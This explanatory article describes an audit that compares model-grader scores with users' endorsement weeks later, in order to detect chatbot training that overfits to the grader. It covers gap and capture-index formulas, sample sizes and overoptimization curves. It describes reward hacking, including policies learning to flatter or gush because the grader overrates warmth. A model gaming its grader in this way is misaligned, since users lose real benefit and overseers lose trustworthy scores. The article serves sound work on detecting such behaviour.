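# Comparing model-grader scores with users' later endorsement to detect overfitting to the grader

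## What is being compared, and why?

Developers often train a chatbot by having a second language model, the grader, score its conversations. Training then makes the behaviour that earned high scores more frequent. When people use the chatbot for advice or comfort, the score can serve as a proxy for the user's benefit or wellbeing. This method is cheap and fast, but the chatbot can drift towards whatever the grader overrates. One way to check for this drift is to survey users days or weeks after a conversation about whether it was good for them, and compare their answers with the grader's scores.

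### One conversation, from first message to survey

A user tells a chatbot that her brother wants to borrow money again and that she does not know how to refuse. The chatbot is the *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the system that picks each action, which here is a reply. Its behaviour changes throughout training, so developers save copies along the way, called *checkpoints*. The *reference checkpoint* is the copy from just before training against the grader begins, and every later change is measured relative to it.

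When the conversation is over, the marker, or *model grader*, receives the transcript and a rubric. A rubric for this case might ask whether the chatbot took her worry seriously, set out her options, left the decision with her and avoided flattery. The grader returns a number, which in training is the *reward*. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), GPT-5 scored whole conversations in a simulated social setting on seven criteria, including goal completion (0 to 10) and effect on the relationship (−5 to 5), and the aggregate score became the reward for the entire exchange. Other graders compare replies. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers training on general-knowledge and advice questions among other topics, the judge compared each reply with a fixed reply from another model and returned one of five verdicts, which the developers mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1.

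Under the type of algorithm that Reflection AI used, the policy writes several replies to the same message, and the update compares each reply's reward with the group average. Suppose four replies to the woman with the brother receive rewards of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The average is 7, so the update makes the last two replies more likely and the first two less likely. The update does not record why the best reply got a 9. If the last point came from a warm opening sentence, such openings become more common, whether or not they help anyone.

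Over thousands of updates, this can lead to *overoptimization*, where training keeps raising the grader's score after the quality it stands for has stopped rising or begun to fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high scores mostly go with quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where the score comes to depend on surface features. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against imperfect reward models and used a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They found that 41% to 66% of the gain in score did not correspond to any gain in true quality.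 A detailed rubric does not prevent the problem, because policies can learn to meet its literal criteria while the reply as a whole gets worse, as *RubricArmor* (2026) reports from earlier work.

Two weeks later the user gets her survey. By then she has sent her refusal, and her brother has accepted it or stopped calling. Her answer goes to the people checking the grader, and it should not influence training.

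The survey needs a real person who lived with the result, but training often doesn't involve one. Reflection AI took its questions from a public bank and kept only the first user message from each conversation, so nobody acted on the replies. The audit therefore needs separate conversations between actual users and a known checkpoint, and the training grader must score those transcripts too.

### Why wellbeing has no answer key

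Unlike the answer to a sum, an assessment of wellbeing can't be checked against a known answer, partly because people disagree about what wellbeing is. In *Position*, which argues that chatbot makers should offer a mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define wellbeing as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes. They concede that the concept is contested and that a tradition going back to Aristotle puts flourishing through virtuous action above pleasant states. A grader with a rubric based on momentary comfort would misjudge both an athlete who is in pain but doing well and a smoker who enjoys a habit he despises.

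Even if everyone agreed on one definition, the outcomes would come too late for the grader. Reduced regret or progress towards a goal appears over the days or weeks after a conversation, and platforms rarely observe it. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which the signal that matters is sparse and noisy, so training relies instead on a proxy that is available for every reply.

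A user's later answer can be informative because anyone who rates advice on the spot is making a forecast. At the end of the chat, the user has to guess how her brother will take the message, and so does any grader. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with hindsight, calls such ratings foresight feedback and argues that they lead training astray. Two weeks later, the user knows how he took it. She may also have facts that never entered the transcript, for instance that the loan was for gambling debts and that she had half known it. Even a better grader would lack this information, because it is not in the text.

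Her answer could still be wrong. The brother may have come round by luck, and she may have grown fond of a chatbot that flatters her. Delayed endorsement is plausibly a better measure than the grader's score, but how much better has to be tested.

### Three different things to ask a user

"What did users say?" is ambiguous, and a good deal of confusion about this audit comes from running three questions together.

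*Immediate satisfaction* is the user's rating at the end of the conversation. The woman with the brother may feel relieved and give five stars. *Delayed endorsement* is her judgment, days or weeks later, of whether that conversation was good for her. A *wellbeing report* is her rating of her mood or how her life is going, which may have nothing to do with the conversation. These three measures can differ without her being inconsistent. She might dislike the conversation because it pressed her on why she always says yes, be glad of it two weeks later, and report a miserable month because her father is ill.

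*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for people after a breakup, collected different kinds of report from its participants. On the first day, they rated how strongly they would recommend the system, which is a measure of immediate satisfaction. The average was 7.92 out of 10 in the chatbot group and 5.80 in the control group. The trial's main outcome, a sustained fall in distress, is a wellbeing report. After seven days, 55.7% of responders in the chatbot group and 22.8% of those in the control group reported a sudden insight. The insight question comes closest to delayed endorsement, but people can have an insight and still wish they had skipped the conversation.

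The wording of the question matters as much as its timing. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that followed chatbot users over repeated sessions, asked separately about the chatbot's competence, the appropriateness of its responses, and participants' regret. Competence ratings rose from session to session, while appropriateness ratings stayed flat. A developer who had asked only about competence would have seen steady improvement. The regret item, which covered what participants had shared and decided during the study, is close to the reverse of delayed endorsement. It showed no significant difference between the personalised chatbots and the control.

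The audit uses delayed endorsement because it is the only one of the three measures that is both collected later and about the conversation itself. Anderson and colleagues recommend established wellbeing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but for evaluating whole studies. That seems right, because life events such as a father's illness or a pay rise average out between the groups in a large randomised trial, but outweigh any effect the chatbot had in a single conversation. The same paper proposes opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later, first for evaluation and only "where validated" as training signals. This proposal has no experimental support yet.

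### How researchers check graders of user benefit today

Two recent benchmarks are reasonably representative of the state of the art. Their judges do the same job as a reward grader, although neither benchmark is a training reward.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, assembled 809 metrics from 26 existing benchmarks and expert submissions. Each metric is one observable behaviour, classed as beneficial (460 metrics) or harmful (349). For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each in a teenage and an adult version, and another model plays the user, with a hidden goal of drawing out the failure. A judge model then reads the finished conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations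 and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* compares its judge's ratings with those of an outside panel of experts in psychology, communication and human-AI interaction. The panel gave 297 ratings on 18 of the metrics, and the majority rating matched the judge in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.667. It is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so these two figures imply chance agreement of about 50%. The experts agreed with one another much less, scoring from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority rating hides this disagreement, and on the metrics with the lowest agreement it is doubtful that the experts had a settled opinion for the judge to match.

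In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a design code for chatbots with the help of psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code forbids, among other things, flattery, deference to questionable claims, invented personal experiences and hooks that prolong the conversation. They took 969 opening messages from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations, 322 as users typed them and 647 rewritten, and derived 3,147 checks for violations. In a first comparison, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%). In a second comparison, with equal numbers of cases for each requirement, agreement was 82.2% (kappa 0.65).

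The breakdown by requirement is more worrying than the averages. The judge agreed with the annotators in only 70% of cases on both flattery and deference, while the annotators agreed with each other in 90% of cases on flattery. Users tend to like both behaviours in the moment, and a policy in training gains most where its grader is mistakenly lenient. An error rate that is tolerable in a benchmark, where the chatbot is fixed, can therefore become the main thing the policy learns to exploit. The size of this risk is unknown because the figures do not show how many of the judge's errors on flattery were lenient.

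Repeatable scores can't replace this sort of comparison. ImpactBench's judge gave the same verdict three times in a row on 82.5% of conversations, which is reassuring only about noise. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel.

All these human raters read transcripts and judged behaviour, not its consequences. EUDAIMONIA's annotators were members of the research group, and Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks behaviour that earlier work links to risk, not demonstrated harm to a user. MIT Media Lab calls its metrics "behavioral proxies" and lists linking them to real outcomes as future work. Neither design could have established that link, because ImpactBench's users are simulated and EUDAIMONIA's come from an anonymised archive. Agreement with experts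 who read a transcript therefore doesn't show whether the user would later endorse the conversation.

When experts and users disagree, the experts may be right. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had clinically trained raters, lay raters and two model judges assess chatbot replies to distressed Reddit posts. The judges substantially agreed with the clinically trained raters. Lay raters noticed only 60% of the replies that both trained raters said endorsed the poster's version of events. The lay raters were assessing replies to other people and did not know what happened later, so the result does not show how users would judge their own conversations in hindsight. It does mean that a mismatch between grader and users is weak evidence against the grader. A constant mismatch would already be present at the reference checkpoint, so the audit looks at how the mismatch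 changes during training.

### The claim

The claim is that if grader scores keep rising from their level at the reference checkpoint but delayed endorsement does not rise with them, the policy is probably overfitting to the grader by learning its particular errors. The *gap* is the standardized grader score minus the standardized delayed endorsement, averaged over a checkpoint's conversations.

No published experiment appears to have run this full audit on a chatbot trained for wellbeing. The closest industry practice is probably Reflection AI's. Every two weeks, the company collected fresh human labels on the latest checkpoints' replies to 200–300 prompts, because it believed only such labels can reliably detect when a policy has drifted from what people prefer. But its labels came from annotators who compared replies without delay and had nothing at stake. The evidence for the audit is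 therefore indirect and comes from experiments with reward models, trials with follow-up surveys, and statistics.

The claim depends on reliability and leakage. Reliability concerns how often the gap widens when training has gone wrong, and how often it widens for other reasons. For example, the gap might widen because a policy learned to flatter less. Such a policy could score well with a sound grader but annoy its users for more than two weeks.

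*Leakage* is any route by which the survey answers influence the policy, the grader or the choice of checkpoint. Sensible decisions can cause it. For example, Reflection AI used its human labels to recalibrate the reward model as well as to watch for drift. Once a label has gone into the reward, training partly optimizes for agreement with it, so the label can no longer serve as an independent check.

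## How is the gap calculated?

To calculate the gap, auditors need the grader's score and the user's later answer for each conversation. They need these from several checkpoints, including the reference checkpoint. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is making sure that the groups of users differ only in which checkpoint they talked to.

### Collecting scores and answers

The auditors randomly assign each participating user to one checkpoint and run all the checkpoints during the same weeks. Otherwise, differences between the users of each checkpoint could affect the gap. For example, people who sign up early for a new release may like chatbots more than others do, and people who ask for advice in late December may have harder family problems.

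Replaying one set of recorded messages to every checkpoint would make the conversations unrealistic, and nobody would experience the consequences of the advice, although it would be cheaper. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that users reword their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes, so it treats each user message as depending on the model's last response. If a late checkpoint praises the woman with the brother for her generosity, she may never say that she wants to refuse. A script recorded with an earlier checkpoint would not show this.

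Letting each user try every checkpoint doesn't work either. She would have heard one answer about the loan before the second conversation, and two weeks later she could hardly say which conversation had helped.

The auditors also keep the grader fixed. They score every transcript with the same model version, rubric, prompt and sampling settings, ideally in one batch at the end. If someone improves the rubric halfway through, later scores will differ from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the policy. If training used several versions of the grader, the auditors calculate a separate gap for each.

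After a fixed delay, say 14 days, every user gets the same question about the conversation, such as "Looking back, was this conversation good for you?", with answers from 1 to 7. The delay is fixed because people know more about how things turned out after six weeks than after two days. The wording should be identical too. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, the user-experience questions referred to "the chatbot" in one group and "the app" in the other. That trial could hardly avoid the difference because its control group had no chatbot, but an audit of checkpoints can use the same wording for everyone.

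*Position* proposes a long-term wellbeing mode and suggests measuring clarity, regret and progress towards goals. Questions about these are sensible additions to the main question about the conversation as a whole, but they shouldn't replace it.

### Putting both measures on one scale

A grader score from 0 to 10 and a survey answer from 1 to 7 can't sensibly be subtracted as they stand. The auditors therefore convert both into standard deviations (SDs) from the reference checkpoint's average:

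standardized grader score = (grader score − reference mean) / reference SD

standardized endorsement = (endorsement − reference mean) / reference SD

gap = average of (standardized grader score − standardized endorsement)

Each measure has its own reference mean and SD, and the average covers the conversations at one checkpoint. The gap is zero by construction at the reference checkpoint, so its value at any later checkpoint is the change from the reference.

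That property addresses Wahi's (2026) concern, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that the size of a raw gap depends on the proxy's units and zero point. Graders often score everything leniently. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small judges scored 23.0 and 9.5 points higher on average than human raters. If the leniency is the same for every conversation, subtracting the reference mean removes it. It should be removed because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged and gives training nothing to exploit.

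The reference values must stay fixed across checkpoints. If the auditors standardized each checkpoint on its own mean, every average would be zero and so would every gap. Dividing by each checkpoint's own SD is a subtler mistake, because training may make the replies more uniform, which would shrink the spread of grader scores and inflate the apparent gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is a partial precedent. It measures gains from the starting point and expresses the truer reward in fixed reference SDs, but it gives each proxy an SD from the full evaluation pool.

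Standardizing assumes that a gain of one SD in grader score should bring a gain of one SD in endorsement. This need not be true, and the gap can widen somewhat without any overfitting if the grader is imperfect.

### Rent, capture index and drop from peak

The formula for the gap comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where Wang and colleagues borrow the economists' word *rent* for reward that true quality does not back. They use three quantities:

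rent = standardized proxy reward − standardized gold reward

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

drop from peak = highest gold reward during training − gold reward at the end

In the audit, the grader's score is the proxy reward, and delayed endorsement replaces the gold reward. Endorsement data is much sparser and noisier. The gold reward was the average of two reward models, which could score any number of replies, and the experiment measured it on 500 prompts every ten training steps. A user answers at most once, and her answer depends on her mood and rating habits as well as on the conversation.

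The capture index is the share of the gain in grader score that endorsement does not match. It is 0 when endorsement has risen as much as the grader score and 1 when endorsement has not risen at all. An index above 1 means that endorsement has fallen below its starting level, and a negative index means that it has risen more than the grader score. Wang and colleagues calculate the index only when the grader score has risen by at least 0.25 SD, because the ratio is unstable for small gains. For example, if the grader score has risen by 0.05 SD, an endorsement gain of 0.05 SD gives an index of 0 and a gain of 0.10 SD gives −1, but no survey of ordinary size can distinguish those two endorsement gains.

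The drop from peak has a different weakness: it tends to show a fall even when there is none, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. When Wang and colleagues simulated training runs with no true loss, measuring from the raw maximum gave an average drop of 0.09 SD. They therefore average each measurement with its neighbours and subtract the mean of the last three measurements from the smoothed peak, which cut the false drop to 0.02 SD.

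### A worked example

The figures below are invented. At the reference checkpoint, the grader's scores average 6.0 (SD 1.5) and endorsement averages 4.8 (SD 1.6). Checkpoints A, B and C come later in training, in that order.

| Checkpoint | Grader mean | Endorsement mean | Grader gain (SD) | Endorsement gain (SD) | Gap | Capture index | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
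| A | 6.9 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0 |
| B | 7.5 | 5.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 7.8 | 4.96 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.15 |

For checkpoint A, the grader gain is (6.9 − 6.0) / 1.5 = 0.60 and the endorsement gain is (5.2 − 4.8) / 1.6 = 0.25. The gap is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, and the capture index is 1 − 0.25/0.60 = 0.58.

Up to A, users benefit from the training, although by less than the grader's scores suggest. Between A and B, the grader's average rises by another 0.40 SD but endorsement doesn't change, so users noticed no benefit from that stretch of training. Between B and C, endorsement falls by 0.15 SD. The capture index for C stays below 1 despite this harm because users still rate C slightly above the reference. Only the drop from peak reveals the harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in training against rubrics, where the gap widened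 from 29 to 44 percentage points while gold reward fell from its peak.

The gap alone can't distinguish these cases. A gap of 0.75 could also come from a grader gain of 0.25 and an endorsement loss of 0.50, which would be a far worse result than checkpoint B. Wahi advises reporting both scores next to the gap, and any audit should do so.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead estimate the exchange rate from early training. They trained a model on legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length, and tracked correct answers separately. Their "regret gap" is the proxy gain minus α times the true gain, where α is the slope of proxy reward on true reward during the first tenth of training, when they assume the two move together. If checkpoint A served as this warm-up period in the invented example, α would be 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, and the regret gap would be 0 at A,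 0.40 at B and 0.96 at C.

This method has the advantage of estimating the exchange rate from the data, but it misses any overfitting that has already happened by A. The slope is also unreliable. In Sahoo and Shenk's own run, the true reward stayed flat near zero, so the slope was probably fitted mostly to noise in the warm-up. The fixed SDs are a better choice for an audit with three or four surveyed checkpoints.

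### How many respondents it takes

Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, give the standard formula for a comparison of two groups:

respondents per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × variance / difference²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the stated size. With these values, the first part of the formula is about 15.7.

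Both standardized measures have a variance of 1 at the reference checkpoint, and in this example we assume the same at later checkpoints. The variance of their difference depends on how strongly they correlate across conversations. At a correlation of 0.4, that variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The gap widens by 0.40 from A to B, and detecting this change takes 15.7 × 1.2 / 0.40², or 118 respondents per checkpoint. Endorsement falls by 0.15 from B to C, and detecting that takes 15.7 / 0.15², or 698 respondents per checkpoint.

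Widening is therefore much easier to detect than harm. It is bigger, and in the step from A to B it consists entirely of the rise in the grader's own scores. The gap is not a more precise measure, because subtracting one measure from another reduces noise only if the two correlate above 0.5 (when their variances are equal). Clifton and colleagues describe a sleep apnoea trial where scores before and after treatment correlated at about 0.7, and using the change in score cut the required number of patients per group from 170 to 112, but at a correlation of 0.4 subtraction adds noise.

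In a small audit with 118 respondents per checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval for the change in endorsement from A to B would be about ±0.26 SD. The auditors could establish that the gap had widened without knowing whether users were somewhat better off, somewhat worse off or unaffected, so they shouldn't report a significant widening as harm.

The capture index is even less certain. If the reference checkpoint also has 118 respondents, the 95% interval for A's index of 0.58 runs from roughly 0.2 to nearly 1, and the interval for B's 0.75 runs from about 0.5 to 1. The drop from peak has the same bias as in the simulations, and there are too few checkpoints for smoothing. If A, B and C were equally good, the highest of their three averages, each based on 118 answers, would still exceed C's by about 0.08 SD on average, which is half the drop in the example. Choosing the comparison in advance,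 here B against C, avoids this bias but still requires 698 respondents.

The correlation of 0.4 is a guess. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.30 with human ratings, and a two-week delay is unlikely to raise the correlation. If it were 0.2, detecting the widening of the gap from A to B would take 157 respondents per checkpoint.

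Several practical matters push the numbers up:

- If the auditors test three steps (reference to A, A to B, B to C), they need a stricter significance threshold, as Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise for multiple comparisons. Dividing 5% by three raises 118 to 158 and 698 to 931.
- Several conversations from one user are not independent. The required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number per user and ICC is the correlation between conversations of the same user. With five conversations each and an ICC of 0.3, the 118 conversations become 260, from 52 users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times too small.
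- All these figures are completed answers, and the auditors must invite more people than that. Larger invitations don't cure the bias that arises when satisfied and dissatisfied users reply at different rates.

Adjusting for a measurement taken before treatment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the measurement's correlation with the outcome. The measurement could be a question that users answer before the conversation, such as how useful they usually find chatbots. If their answers correlated at 0.5 with later endorsement, the required sample size would fall from 698 to 524. The grader's score is unsuitable because it comes after the conversation and training has changed it, so adjusting for it would remove part of the difference under study.

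Running the whole procedure on a case with a known answer is a useful check before interpreting any gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent here is to split the reference checkpoint's users at random into two groups and calculate the difference between their gaps. With 118 users in each group, that difference should fall within about ±0.28 in 19 out of 20 splits. If it often falls outside that range, the auditors have underestimated their noise. The same paper cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

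### Rank correlation and pairwise agreement

Researchers who validate graders more often report a rank correlation, which measures whether conversations with higher grader scores also get higher ratings from people. It suits validation because it ignores how lenient the grader is overall. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) concludes that judges and humans agree more stably on order than on absolute scores.

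Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, which is a serious defect for this audit. If training teaches the policy a warm opening that adds one point to every grader score and does nothing for users, the order of conversations within the checkpoint stays the same, and so does the rank correlation. In the worked example, the gap would widen by 0.67 SD. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports a small example from another field. A judge ranked code samples much as a human rater did (correlation 0.77), but its scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's scores did. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, and the human may have been wrong rather than the judge, but the rank correlation alone would have hidden the discrepancy.

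Rank correlation can also fall when the grader has not become less accurate. If a trained policy scores between 8 and 9 in nearly every conversation, the scores barely distinguish one conversation from another. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their scores had correlations with human scores of 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the true matches, all of which humans scored high. The paper notes that a narrow spread of scores by itself lowers a rank correlation.

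Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between proxy reward and correct answers over a moving window during training. It stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, showing that the two had little to do with each other. The regret gap, which ended at about 1.1, was needed to show how much unearned reward had accumulated.

Pairwise agreement, or ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the better output higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines it for several outputs that answer the same input. The audit has no such pairs, because each user brings a different problem and talks to only one checkpoint. The auditors would have to compare one user's answer of 5 about a loan with a student's 6 about an exam, and part of the difference would come from how generously each person rates things in surveys.

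Even with proper pairs, the measure counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified kind of policy, that some errors matter much less to training than others. An error on an output the policy almost never produces has a negligible effect, and scoring a mediocre output too low can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it. Their alternative measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy, though sometimes still weakly. An earlier paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, and warned that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization.

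The mean gap can also miss grader errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the grader scores comforting conversations one SD too high and challenging ones one SD too low, and the policy produces equal numbers of both. The mean gap is zero, even though training is about to push the policy towards comfort. A low rank correlation at the reference checkpoint could reveal this problem before the gap opens, while the gap measures how far the policy has already moved towards comfort.

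*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing mean rewards, the standard method, misses discrepancies among the highest-scoring outputs, which have more influence on training. It instead compares the whole distributions of the two rewards, using 2,000 held-out instructions. A survey can do something similar with a *calibration curve*, the average delayed endorsement at each level of grader score. If users endorse conversations that scored 9 no more than those that scored 7, the higher score no longer indicates a conversation that users value more. With 118 respondents, however, the top tenth contains only about 12 people, so the survey could detect only a very large discrepancy there.

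## What do the two curves do when a grader is overoptimized?

The two curves are the grader's scores and a truer measure of quality, each plotted over a training run. A survey of real users would give only three or four points on the second curve, but researchers can draw all of it by using a large reward model's scores in place of people's judgments. A *reward model* is a language model that outputs a single score for a reply, usually after training on examples of which of two replies people preferred.

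In these experiments, a "gold" reward model defines what counts as good. It labels pairs of replies, and a "proxy" model learns from those labels. Training then rewards the policy using only the proxy's scores. The gold model scores the same replies, but those scores are only recorded. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

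### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, which is also where the audit's gap starts, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

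They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. Reinforcement learning does change the policy. To measure how far either method had moved the replies from those of the initial policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability under the optimized policy / probability under the initial policy)

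The average covers replies from the optimized policy. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

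The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A larger a makes the initial climb steeper, and a larger b makes the curve bend over sooner. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.72 times that distance. Beyond these return points, both formulas predict replies that are worse than before any optimization. The proxy's score kept rising throughout, eventually in rough proportion to d.

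Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The exact formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep slope at the start, which they concede cannot be right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. But a quadratic in d fitted those data about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for the logarithm in the formula.

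Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold curves peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size had surprisingly little effect on the final gap between proxy and gold scores, which was almost the same for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and they warn that more capable systems might manipulate the proxy in ways these curves do not describe.

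### Why the grader's score keeps rising

Gao and colleagues explain a and b with two versions of Goodhart's law. The *regressional* version requires only noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus random error, the replies with the highest proxy scores rank that high partly because their errors happen to be positive. The gold score therefore rises less than the proxy's score, but it never falls.

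If grader scores and endorsement are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected gain in endorsement is r times the gain in grader score, with both measured in standard deviations. Noise alone therefore produces a capture index of 1 − r from the first step. The worked example in the previous section assumed a correlation of 0.4. At checkpoint A, the grader's score had risen by 0.60 SD, so the expected endorsement gain from noise alone was 0.24 SD, close to the example's 0.25 SD. Noise can therefore account for the gap at A. At checkpoint C, the expected gain was 0.48 SD but the example had only 0.10 SD, so the gap there needs another explanation.

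That explanation may be the *extremal* version, which begins when the policy writes replies unlike those the proxy learned from. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it even where extra text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of the fall in their gold scores, because simple noise cannot cause a fall.

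An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a fixed grader can produce both the rise and the fall. Suppose the chatbot can give three replies to the woman whose brother wants money. One helps her word a refusal (true benefit 0.9), one offers generic advice (0.6), and one gushes about her generosity (0.4). The grader's score is 0.6 × benefit + 0.4 × warmth. With invented warmth values of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the replies score 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64. Training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimization.

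| | Helps with refusal | Generic advice | Gushes | Mean grader score | Mean true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| λ = 0.02 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| λ = 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Mild optimization helps users because it mostly replaces generic advice with the useful reply, and the grader ranks those two correctly. Once the generic advice is gone, the model can raise its score further only by gushing. A validation study at the reference checkpoint would probably have passed this grader, since the reply it misjudges made up 2% of the sample.

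Optimizing an imperfect proxy can produce patterns other than the familiar rise and fall. Wahi, drawing on an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviours that optimization makes more common.

### A plateau instead of a fall

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang et al., 2026), the source of the audit's formulas, repeated this type of experiment with tighter controls. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy, and ran each of the four combinations three times. The Qwen proxy was more accurate with equal training data, so they gave it less data until both proxies agreed with the gold score on 79.8% of held-out pairs. The two reward models behind the gold score had 8 billion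 parameters each, and their scores correlated at 0.925. Judges from a third model family, Gemma, agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs.

Each run lasted 600 steps, with a KL penalty that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The proxy's score rose steadily, but the gold score levelled off. In one run with a Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end.

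Across the four combinations, the drop from peak was between 0.00 and 0.10 SD, on a measure that averages 0.02 SD even when nothing has been lost. Any users of these policies would have lost very little from the later training, and would still have been better off than at the start. For example, the Gemma judges preferred the final replies of the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy to its original replies about two-thirds of the time.

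Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In single exploratory runs, the drop was 0.067 SD with a looser penalty and at most 0.007 SD with tighter ones. However, 0.067 is within the range they found at the standard setting. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs, which fits the explanation. When they did vary it, its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early. If the same happened here, some of these policies may not have reached the point where the gold score falls.

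The final capture index depended on the policy as well as the proxy, so an auditor can't treat it as a property of the grader alone. It was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies but 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, a difference that Wang and colleagues attribute to the Llama model's weaker starting quality. Early values were also poor predictors of final ones. For the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy, the index was −0.14 at a KL divergence of 4 nats, meaning that the gold score had risen more than the proxy's, but 0.43 at the end of training.

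### What the policies learned

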